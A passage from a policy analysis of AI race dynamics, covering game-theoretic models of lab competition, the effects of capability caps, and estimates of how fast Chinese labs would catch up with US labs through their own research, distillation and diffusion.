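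In the model, labs seem to race because they might gain a lead, whether or not they have one now. Gan tests this with an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so research no longer improves any lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research also contributes the same fraction to the shared frontier as to the shared danger, so a lab weighs the whole danger against its own impatience. The labs then move at the coordinated pace, with an average research share of 0.06%. They slow down as much as they would under the common rule, even though the domestic margin is always zero.

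A ceiling doesn't reproduce that result. It removes A's current lead, but any lab may still win a new one after the ceiling lifts. Real publication doesn't reproduce it either. A lab keeps its head start until it publishes, it can keep some research private, and foreign labs can read whatever it publishes.

### Whether close rivals race harder

Armstrong and colleagues reach a much less comfortable conclusion about labs without a margin. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's precautions depend entirely on its distance from the second team:

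s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Here Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams, and e is their enmity, from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. The second team could win by setting its precautions more than Δ below the leader's. It decides against this if the extra risk outweighs the benefit of winning, which is the case as long as the leader's precautions are no higher than Δ/e.

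With full enmity and a gap of 0.2, the leader takes precautions of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60%. With no gap, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain. Armstrong and colleagues therefore give the strongest theoretical support for protecting a margin, although in their formula a small margin adds little safety.

They found that more information about capabilities raised the risk of disaster. With two fully hostile teams, and differences in skill that can be twice as large as differences in precautions, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows anyone's capability, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if all capabilities are public. Under a ceiling with good measurement, every lab at the limit would know that its rivals were exactly level, which is the worst position in the model. But the model's teams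 choose their precautions once, for a single race, and have no regulator and no chance to respond to one another later.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) make a related argument about the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, each puts a larger part of its own into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though success has a negative expected value. According to Dziuda, this is because a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

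Gan gets a similar pattern in a different model, where each additional lab brings its own computing power. With two labs, they spend 11% of their computing power on research. With three, they spend 50%, and with four, 95%, the most the model allows. A ceiling can turn a lab that was five months behind, with little hope of winning, into a serious contender, so it could raise the number of serious competitors at the restart without creating new labs.

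The two models differ on what one firm can achieve by restraining itself. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, the size of the prize determines whether rivals respond to slight restraint by slowing down or speeding up. With his main numbers they do neither, and even extreme restraint slows them only partly. The commitment would have to be credible in either case, and Anthropic's revision of its own policy suggests that this is hard for a company to achieve without a law.

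The size of the gap also matters in research on competition between states. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a state that is behind will often leave a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader. This holds when the two are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. If labs behave the same way, bringing a follower up to the leader's level could prompt it to take risks. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader can sometimes avoid this through a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

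### Level rivals that wait for each other

Close rivals don't always race harder. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any time while safety improves at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what current safety methods can handle. Once it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

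- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep up a safe pace together.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last.
- If λ > (1 − g)α, pacing can last and constant racing can't.

In these conditions, λ measures the danger of racing, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

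In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, the leader starts slightly ahead and exactly at the limit of safety. If the follower will slow to a safe pace once it catches up, the leader does best by slowing immediately and letting it catch up. If the follower will keep racing, slowing down lowers the leader's expected profits by about 1.5%, so the leader races. In the safe outcome, the leader gives up its whole domestic margin, but this does no harm because both firms then keep to the same pace.

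An understanding to go slowly works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. If a firm can hide a new model for some time before deploying it, the firm can break the understanding and build a lead before its rivals notice. The longer it can hide the model, the larger the lead. When the danger is moderate, the understanding survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models. Anthropic's release pause could therefore make its competitors more suspicious unless evaluators can report what the company is building during the pause.

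They disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether it is dangerous for firms to know each other's progress, because the firms in their model can react to each other. In a single race, a firm that learns its rival is level has a reason to cut precautions. In a long competition, a firm with the same knowledge can notice when its rival speeds up, and the rival may hold back to avoid setting off a race. Frontier labs release several models a year and watch each other closely, so they seem closer to the second case. A lab might still treat the last step before AI that can improve itself as a single race, because it might never get another chance to catch up.

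### The restart after a cap

The domestic margin matters most when a cap ends. If the government lifts a ceiling without replacing it, several labs resume with equal capabilities, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model they then take no precautions. A freeze would keep the earlier gaps between labs and so preserve some precaution, but only a small amount if the margin is a few weeks.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' argument implies that the danger grows with the number of labs that reach the ceiling before it lifts. A brief ceiling might let only the second lab catch up with the leader, while a year would give most of the field time to do so. A government that intended to lift the ceiling without another rule to replace it would therefore have reason to keep it brief, even though that leaves less time for safety work.

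In Gan's model, the labs go back to racing as soon as the common rule ends, because the prize rewards speed again, but they keep what they learned about safety. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Labs race faster when their systems are safer, which offsets some of this benefit. When Gan makes safety research more productive, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Requiring more safety research has a similar weakness if the rule doesn't limit speed. When a quarter of all computing power goes to safety, racing labs put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%.

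In Fudenberg and Koh's model, equally advanced firms can wait together if their systems are not too far beyond what safety methods can handle, but they race if the gap is too large. A cap that lasted long enough for safety research to catch up could therefore let the labs wait together instead of racing when it lifted. Keeping the evaluators in place afterward would help, because each lab could see whether the others were still waiting.

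A risk ceiling or rate limit that took effect when the original cap ended would do more than a preserved margin of seven weeks, because it could hold back every domestic lab for longer and wouldn't depend on the leading lab's caution. The margin is most valuable as insurance in case Congress lets a cap expire without agreeing on a replacement.

### The charge that leaders want to lock in their position

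Some critics worry instead that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz for this warning. Leading labs have tried to influence the debate. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

A company's support for a common rule is weak evidence of this motive. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want such rules because shared limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, a reason that would apply to followers as well as leaders. But a rule can protect a company regardless of why the company supported it, and Gan defines his common rule as the one that maximizes the labs' combined profit. His calculation leaves out customers, who would wait years longer for better systems.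 For that reason, Gan distinguishes agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, and he doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

Which charge is true depends on the cap.

| Cap | When it erodes the leader's margin | When it locks in the leader's position |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | When it lasts longer than the follower's lag | When a follower would otherwise have overtaken the leader |
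| Rate limit or freeze | Never, if every lab complies | Always, since no lab can gain on another |
| Training-compute cap | When the leader owes its lead to larger training runs | When the leader owes its lead to better methods |
| Compute floor | When the safety research that labs must publish helps followers | When the leader has the most chips |
| R&D-model lag | When followers may use the leader's older models | When each lab has only its own models |
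| Risk ceiling | When the leader's systems are more dangerous and its safety knowledge is no better | When the leader has much more safety knowledge |

The rules that best protect a careful leader are also the most open to the complaint that they entrench incumbents. A rate limit keeps the leading lab ahead of its rivals for as long as it lasts, whether or not the lab uses the time well. The domestic lead has changed hands often since 2024, so a long freeze would turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one.

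A single cap can also narrow the leader's margin while keeping new companies out. If labs need expensive audits before they may train anything near a ceiling, the second and third labs can afford them and catch up with the leader, but a new company can't afford to enter. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results suggest that having fewer competitors might even reduce the risk, and they find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances. A government that relied on this argument would accept less competition in exchange for a safer race, and it would need some other way to protect customers.

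## How fast a follower catches a leader that stops or slows

How long a country can keep a cap in force depends on how fast foreign labs catch up. AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would take about a year to catch up. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how both estimates can be true, and works out what happens if the leader slows down instead of stopping.

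Gan's paper is a single-author working paper with illustrative inputs. The lead and the catch-up time are AI Futures Project's own estimates, given without a calculation in a post written in "the better part of a week". In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project expected China to be only three to six months behind. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, but the simple version is short enough to check by hand.

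### Raw lead and catch-up time

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two ways to measure a gap in months. The usual backward-looking measure, or raw lead, is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier.

Catch-up time is a forward-looking measure that assumes the leader stops completely today. This assumption changes the estimate if the follower learns from the leader, because a leader that kept working would keep producing things for the follower to learn from.

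### Own research and diffusion

Gan divides the follower's progress into two parts. Own research is the progress it would make without the leader, and diffusion is what it takes from the leader. In the simplest version, own research adds a fixed amount each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap. The follower's speed is then

a + dG

where a is own research per month, G is the gap in capability, and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower that is far behind has plenty to copy and moves quickly. Once it has almost drawn level, there is little left to copy, and it depends on its own research.

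Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes a similar distinction for labs with little computing power. These labs can invent better methods, replicate the frontier labs' innovations or train on the output of rivals' models. Only inventing better methods gives them a chance of overtaking the frontier labs, since copying mainly helps them catch up.

Other economic models also assume that diffusion is proportional to the gap. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) does so for a country that imports AI technology, with a rate that depends on conditions such as trade openness. The assumption is therefore conventional, but its use in these models isn't evidence about AI labs. A report by the research organisation RAND describes an opposite tendency, in which better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce each other until followers can no longer catch up. Gan's equation doesn't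 include this feedback from deployment, and in it a wider gap always makes the follower faster.

### A full stop

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks each month by the follower's whole speed, a + dG. The quantity G + a/d therefore shrinks at the constant proportional rate d, like a radioactive substance. It starts at G + a/d and has fallen to a/d when the follower draws level, so

e^(−dT) = (a/d) / (G + a/d) = 1 / (1 + dG/a)

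and the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

Suppose the raw lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12. Let one unit of capability be the progress the follower makes in a month while it keeps pace with the leader. The gap is then 6 units, so the inputs give two conditions: a + 6d = 1, and ln(1 + 6d/a)/d = 12. The solution is a ≈ 0.203 and d ≈ 0.133. About 20% of the follower's progress comes from its own research and the other 80% from diffusion.

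If the leader continues at full speed, the follower reaches the leader's present level in six months. If the leader stops, the follower takes twelve months, because it slows as the gap closes. After six months it has covered more than two thirds of the distance and is 1.86 units behind, and its speed has fallen from 1 unit a month to 0.45. Its speed is 0.20 units a month when it catches up.

Catching up takes longer than the raw lead only because diffusion fades. If the follower kept its initial speed, it would catch up in six months. That could happen if it still had a backlog of the leader's findings to absorb, or could keep distilling the leader's best model at the same rate. A follower that stole the leader's weights could close most of the gap at once.

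The 12 months are an input to this calculation, so the model can't confirm them. What it adds is the amount of diffusion that the two estimates imply when taken together. AI Futures Project's range for the lead leaves that amount quite uncertain:

| Raw lead | Catch-up time | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Own research's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% | 6% |
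| 6 months | 12 months | 80% | 20% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58% | 42% |

For a given catch-up time, a longer raw lead implies a more independent follower. This matters little if the leader stops for less than a year, but a great deal if it plans to slow down for several years.

### A leader that slows down

If the leader advances at a speed v instead of stopping, the gap changes each month by v − a − dG. It moves towards the level at which this is zero:

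G* = (v − a) / d

If v is at least as large as a, this level isn't negative, and the follower never overtakes. If v is smaller, the gap reaches zero after a finite time. To avoid being overtaken, the leader therefore only has to match the speed of the follower's own research. It doesn't have to match the follower's total speed, because most of that speed comes from the leader and shrinks as the gap closes.

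With the same figures as before, a leader that slows to half speed stays ahead indefinitely, but its lead shrinks from 6 units towards 2.2. If the leader slows to a tenth of full speed, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months. The table compares these results with those for a follower that keeps moving at 1 unit a month whatever the leader does.

| Leader's speed (units a month) | Overtaken, if the follower's speed never changes | Overtaken, if 80% of its progress starts as diffusion |
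|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.1 | 6.7 months | 16.3 months |
| 0.2 | 7.5 months | 42 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | Never; gap settles at 2.2 units |
| 1 | Never; gap stays at 6 units | Never; gap stays at 6 units |

If the government wants to keep the national lead for a long time, this favours a domestic rate limit over a complete freeze. How strict the limit could safely be depends on the size of the lead and the catch-up time. With a raw lead of four months, the leader could slow to 6% of full speed without ever being overtaken, but with a raw lead of eight months it could slow only to 42%. The catch-up time, which AI Futures Project estimates at a year, matters even more. If it were eight months and the lead were six, the follower's own research would provide 55% of its progress, and a leader at half speed would be overtaken after about 32 months.

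A leader above the threshold still shortens the time it could later stop without being caught. At half speed, the time a follower would need to catch a stopped leader falls from 12 months to 8.2 after a year, and eventually to 6.8. If a government planned to slow the leader to half speed for two years and then halt it for a year, the follower would catch up before the halt ended.

Gan's fuller model lets research speed up as AI systems improve and computing power grows. It covers the same takeoff period as Gan's study of racing domestic labs. When the model is fitted to the same lead and catch-up time, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. Because speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader can stay above that speed by using about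 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed.

Some of the slower policies fall below this. If the leader puts 0.5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, the follower can overtake after about 20 months. The common rule that seemed best for three domestic labs allows only 0.06% for capability research, and a foreign follower then overtakes after about 13.6 months. At that point, the domestic labs would still have more than four years left in their 69-month takeoff.

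Other rules keep the leading country in front but greatly shorten the time it could stop before a follower caught up. The shortest catch-up time is 4.5 months under a floor that leaves 5% of compute for capability research (as in AI Futures Project's example), 3.9 months under an R&D-model lag, and 1.5 months under a risk ceiling.

### When the leader starts again

According to the equation, if the leader stops for six months and then returns to full speed, the gap widens again from 1.86 units, because a follower that close behind moves at less than half the leader's speed. The leader regains half of its lost lead in about five months, and after a year the gap is back to 5.2 units.

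A leader can regain its lead even after the follower has caught up. If it stops for 12 months and then works at full speed for 12, it ends up 4.8 units ahead. If it worked at half speed for the whole two years, it would make the same total progress but end up only 2.4 units ahead, because the follower would have more to copy along the way.

A more extreme case in the fuller model has a similar result. The leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps advancing and passes the leader's frozen level. The leader still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6, because its computing power kept growing during the pause and the follower stopped benefiting from diffusion when it took the lead.

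On these assumptions, a country that uses its lead to work on safety doesn't lose it permanently. The objection that a cap uses up the country's lead is weaker if most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, but it keeps its full force if the follower relies on its own research, because then the follower doesn't slow down as it catches up. Gan also notes that a temporary lead could be valuable if a country could use it before either side finished the race. Two years behind a rival could be long enough for serious harm, even if the original leader later won.

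### Growing compute and later pauses

The simple version assumes the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. In practice the follower's computing power grows, and on Gan's assumptions this doubles its research speed every year.

To show the effect, Gan has both countries pause at their present levels for some time. The follower then resumes in secret while the leader stays paused. The catch-up time depends on when it resumes:

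| Time since both countries paused | Follower's catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 months | 10.25 months |
| 12 months | 8.61 months |
| 18 months | 7.10 months |
| 24 months | 5.74 months |

After two years, the follower's own research is four times as fast as it would have been at the start. Diffusion is no faster, so the catch-up time falls by about half instead of three quarters. The simple formula gives a similar catch-up time of 5.1 months when *a* is four times as large and the gap is still 6 units. The length of the takeoff has little effect. When Gan doubles it to 36 months and refits the model, the catch-up time after two years is 5.80 months.

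Even if the leader never pauses and both countries race at full speed, catch-up time in the fuller model falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9. A government that saves its lead for a later, more dangerous stage may therefore gain less time than it would by using it now, although safety researchers might learn more from the stronger systems available by then.

Growing compute also affects the choice of rate limit. Suppose a government fixes the limit at 0.5 units a month, half the leader's original speed. If the follower's own research starts at 0.20 units a month and doubles every year, it passes 0.5 after about 16 months, after which the follower is on course to overtake. Setting the limit at half the speed the leader could otherwise have reached avoids this, as long as both sides' compute grows at the same rate. But it lets the leader go faster every year, so the slowdown is smaller in absolute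 terms than it first appears.

### Followers with more computing power

In Gan's main example, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. Gan also considers more independent followers, all of which start six months behind. In every case except the last, the follower's own research replaces diffusion while its initial speed stays the same. In the last case, the follower has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion. The figures in the compute column are the squares of those for own research, because of the square-root rule.

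| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Own research relative to the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time at the start | After both pause for 12 months | After both pause for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 8.61 months | 5.74 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 months | 5.91 months | 3.55 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 months | 4.61 months | 2.60 months |
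| 0% | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months | 3.26 months | 1.71 months |
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 months | 2.37 months | 1.22 months |

The 1.7% looks low beside rough counts of chips. According to *Why America Wins*, OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%, so DeepSeek had up to a tenth or a fifth as much as OpenAI. A follower with that share would catch up in roughly seven and a half to nine months, not 12. The 12-month estimate could still be right, since a follower may have worse methods or use more of its compute for customers, which would slow its own research. But the chip counts suggest that 12 months is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, unless Chinese labs make poor use of their chips. AI Futures Project also notes that China could catch up if it concentrated its compute in one project more effectively than the United States.

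Without diffusion, the catch-up time has a simple form. If the follower is L months behind and its research capacity is k times the leader's,

T = 12 · log₂[1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) / k]

where the 12 is the number of months in which research speed doubles. With L = 6 and k = 1, T is 4.4 months. This is shorter than the raw lead because the follower repeats the leader's last six months of work with today's larger supply of compute.

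Domestic rivals are closer to this case than to the main example, since the leading American labs have computing power of the same order. For a lab 47 days behind, the median domestic margin since August 2025, the formula gives a catch-up time of about 43 days. A leading lab that stops alone can't count on the extra months that diffusion gives it against a distant and dependent follower. The national margin may lengthen under a cap on capability, but domestic rivals would still catch the leading lab in about the time its raw lead suggests.

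In all these calculations, the follower's plans are fixed. Gan assumes that a foreign government wouldn't respond to an American pause by buying more chips or moving compute from customers to research. A larger investment would raise *a*, which would shorten the catch-up time and raise the overtaking threshold. If the follower instead slowed down in response to the pause, the effects would be reversed.

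### How policy can lengthen catch-up time

A government can try to slow the follower's own research, for example by restricting chip exports, or to reduce diffusion by improving security at its country's labs. Gan shows that, for small changes, each 1% cut in the follower's own research adds 1% of the raw lead to the catch-up time, while each 1% cut in diffusion adds 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead.

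If the catch-up time is 12 months and the raw lead is six, a 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. With a raw lead of four months, the cut in diffusion adds about 0.8 months and the cut in own research about 0.4. With a lead of eight months, the cut in diffusion adds about 0.4 months and the cut in own research about 0.8. AI Futures Project's estimates range too widely to show which cut would gain more time.

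Larger changes in the fuller model add between one and three months:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Speed of its own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months |

Halving the growth of research capacity adds the least because it doesn't reduce the follower's present capacity and takes effect gradually. Gan doesn't estimate what these changes would cost or whether a government could achieve them. Halving diffusion may be much harder than slowing the growth of research capacity, so the table can't be used to rank the policies by value for money.

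The gains are modest partly because Gan applies each change when the leader stops, with the gap still at its old size. A government that acted earlier would also widen the gap. In the simple version, with the leader at full speed, the gap eventually settles at (1 − a)/d. Halving diffusion doubles this gap to 12 units and raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 24. Halving the follower's own research widens the gap only to 6.8 units and raises the catch-up time to 17 months. Because the gap takes time to adjust, the catch-up time is 16 months if diffusion halves on the day the leader stops and 21 months if it halves a year earlier.

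A pause could itself provide some of this benefit. AI Futures Project suggests that if American companies slowed down while rapidly improving their security, the United States might have a larger lead at superhuman levels of capability than if it had raced. It argues that, at present, Chinese labs could steal such systems soon after American companies built them. In Gan's terms, the country would give up some of G for a lower d.

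Anthropic makes a more ambitious claim, that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against both the evasion of export controls and distillation. In the simple version, with the follower's own research unchanged, the diffusion rate would have to fall to half its present value for a 12-month lead and to a quarter for a 24-month lead. Chip controls alone couldn't achieve either lead, because even a follower with no research of its own would stay within about seven and a half months of the leader if diffusion continued at 13% of the gap each month.

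## How much foreign labs draw on the leader

How much a domestic cap would reduce the US lead over China depends on what share of Chinese labs' progress comes from American labs. Nobody has measured that share directly.

### The measured gap

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through a service the developer controls. The best open-weight models now come mainly from China, so this comparison reasonably approximates the gap between the United States and China. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max in Epoch AI's spring 2026 scores.

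Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This is a generous test, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in as few as 5% of statistical resamples of the scores. If Epoch had required the open model's score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Its previous analysis, which ended in October 2025, found a lag of three months.

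Government testers have concentrated on hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lagged the frontier by four to seven months. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. In its 2025 tests, open models had lagged by six to ten months.

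The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported a longer gap in May. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, and found the model about eight months behind.

More recent figures mostly fall between these. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3 in October, and about seven months on a visual reasoning test in September. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months. The autumn figures therefore put the national margin in the upper half of AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months.

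### Why benchmark gaps can mislead

A model can match the frontier on one test and be far behind on another. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after the release, British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 cases on average.

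Developers also choose which results to publish. On the tests that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, the model seemed to be about two months behind. CAISI got eight months using tests it chose before seeing any results, including some that aren't public. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek estimated in its technical report that V4 was three to six months behind, a larger gap than its published scores implied.

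Epoch AI suspects that open-model developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively than closed labs do, which would make private tests more informative. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The true factor may be smaller, because private testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse.

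Gaps in percent are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Epoch AI published its estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag on cyber tasks the same month. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because good models all score near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. Across all the tests, CAISI's scale implies that GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

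Even a sound estimate of the lag in months describes only the past. As yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index in June, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long GLM's developer would need to get from 51 to 60.

Public tests miss unreleased models such as Mythos, so a government that relied on them could underestimate how much time it had for a cap. But a lab six months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

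### What foreign labs take from American ones

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation" for what Chinese labs do. A cyclist who rides close behind another faces less wind and can keep up with less effort. Distillation is one of several ways a lab can get this benefit, and a cap would affect each differently.

Publication is the best-documented channel. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A product can also reveal something its developer never publishes. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release showed that the approach worked at scale, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

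A cap on capability would stop American labs from providing more proofs of this kind above the permitted level, but they could still publish papers. A compute floor that required them to publish safety research would give foreign labs more to read. This is one reason the AI Futures Project would limit compulsory publication to safety work when the United States acts alone, although it favours publishing all AI research under an international agreement.

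The evidence on distillation comes largely from the companies that complain about it. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Arbel and Tokson add that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT and repeated GPT-4's jokes. This is weaker evidence, because the web is full of ChatGPT's answers and a lab can collect them by accident.

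Even if Anthropic's count is right, it doesn't show how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Kimi K3's uneven results may be a clue. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain its weakness at hacking. American companies block much of that work in their public models, so a lab that learned from those models' answers would see little of it. Moonshot might instead have put less effort into hacking.

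A ceiling would leave foreign labs with only existing American models to learn from. Other caps could do less to limit this learning. A compute floor, for example, would require American companies to spend most of their computing power on outside customers, some of whom might be distilling their models.

An R&D-model lag could even favour foreign labs. AI Futures Project expects that the public would get new models before American labs could use them for AI research, and it counts this as an advantage because society would have more time to respond. But the rule wouldn't bind Chinese labs. A Chinese lab that could get access to the newest American model could use it for research while American labs had to use models nine months old. Anthropic says Chinese labs already use American models to speed up their research. A government that chose this cap would therefore need strong controls on foreign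 access.

Chinese labs once gained a good deal from American open-weight models. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 reasoning model on Meta's openly released Llama model. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it, so the benefit went both ways. The strongest open models are now Chinese, and American companies gain from them too. A cap could stop an American lab from releasing a more capable open model, but it couldn't recall earlier ones. UK AISI notes that people can copy released weights, remove their safeguards and run them where nobody can monitor them.

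Much less is known about staff movement. Arbel and Tokson list the poaching of researchers among the ways AI knowledge spreads, and ChinaTalk mentions ideas that spread from house parties in San Francisco, but neither estimates how much this helps Chinese labs. Fewer researchers may now be moving to the United States. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work. A cap would not stop this spread of knowledge and might increase it, since researchers who could no longer work at the frontier in California would have a new reason to leave.

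Theft of weights could close the gap faster than any other channel. Arbel and Tokson cite one known breach of a major AI company, in which intruders took proprietary data, and warn that others may have gone undetected. AI Futures Project claims that American companies couldn't keep out a determined state, but that isn't evidence that a state has taken a frontier model. A cap would limit what a thief could get, since no American lab would have a system above the permitted level, but it would not protect the methods that labs developed while they waited. A risk ceiling is particularly weak here because, as AI Futures Project points out, an assessor who looks only at a company's own short-term risk may ignore the danger that a competitor will steal or distill its model.

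Chinese labs can also buy the specialised datasets and practice tasks that American labs use. ChinaTalk describes how they train on them for less money. Most caps would not stop this, because the suppliers could continue to sell.

A domestic cap would therefore mainly reduce what foreign labs learn from new American models. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely, which would mean that following saves it about seven months. This estimate is rough, because nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done without American models to follow, but it suggests that they depend on those models a good deal.

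### What Chinese labs could do alone

Chips are the main limit on Chinese labs' own research. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power as China. If the leading labs differed by the same ratio, a Chinese lab would have about 6% of its American rival's computing power and, under Gan's model, would take about nine months to catch up.

The ratio of American to Chinese computing power depends heavily on American policy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in total computing power. He cites IFP projections that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, about ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips.

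China can't yet make up the difference itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis estimating that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs therefore look for other ways to use American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in South-East Asian data centres on chips that they could not legally import. When Anthropic published its paper in May, American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

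Chinese companies also have less money. The six leading ones together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. State support makes up some of the difference, and Anthropic says the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors.

Better methods could partly make up for fewer chips. Epoch AI's data allow a rough comparison, in which the training compute of GPT-5 and Grok 4 is speculative:

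| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
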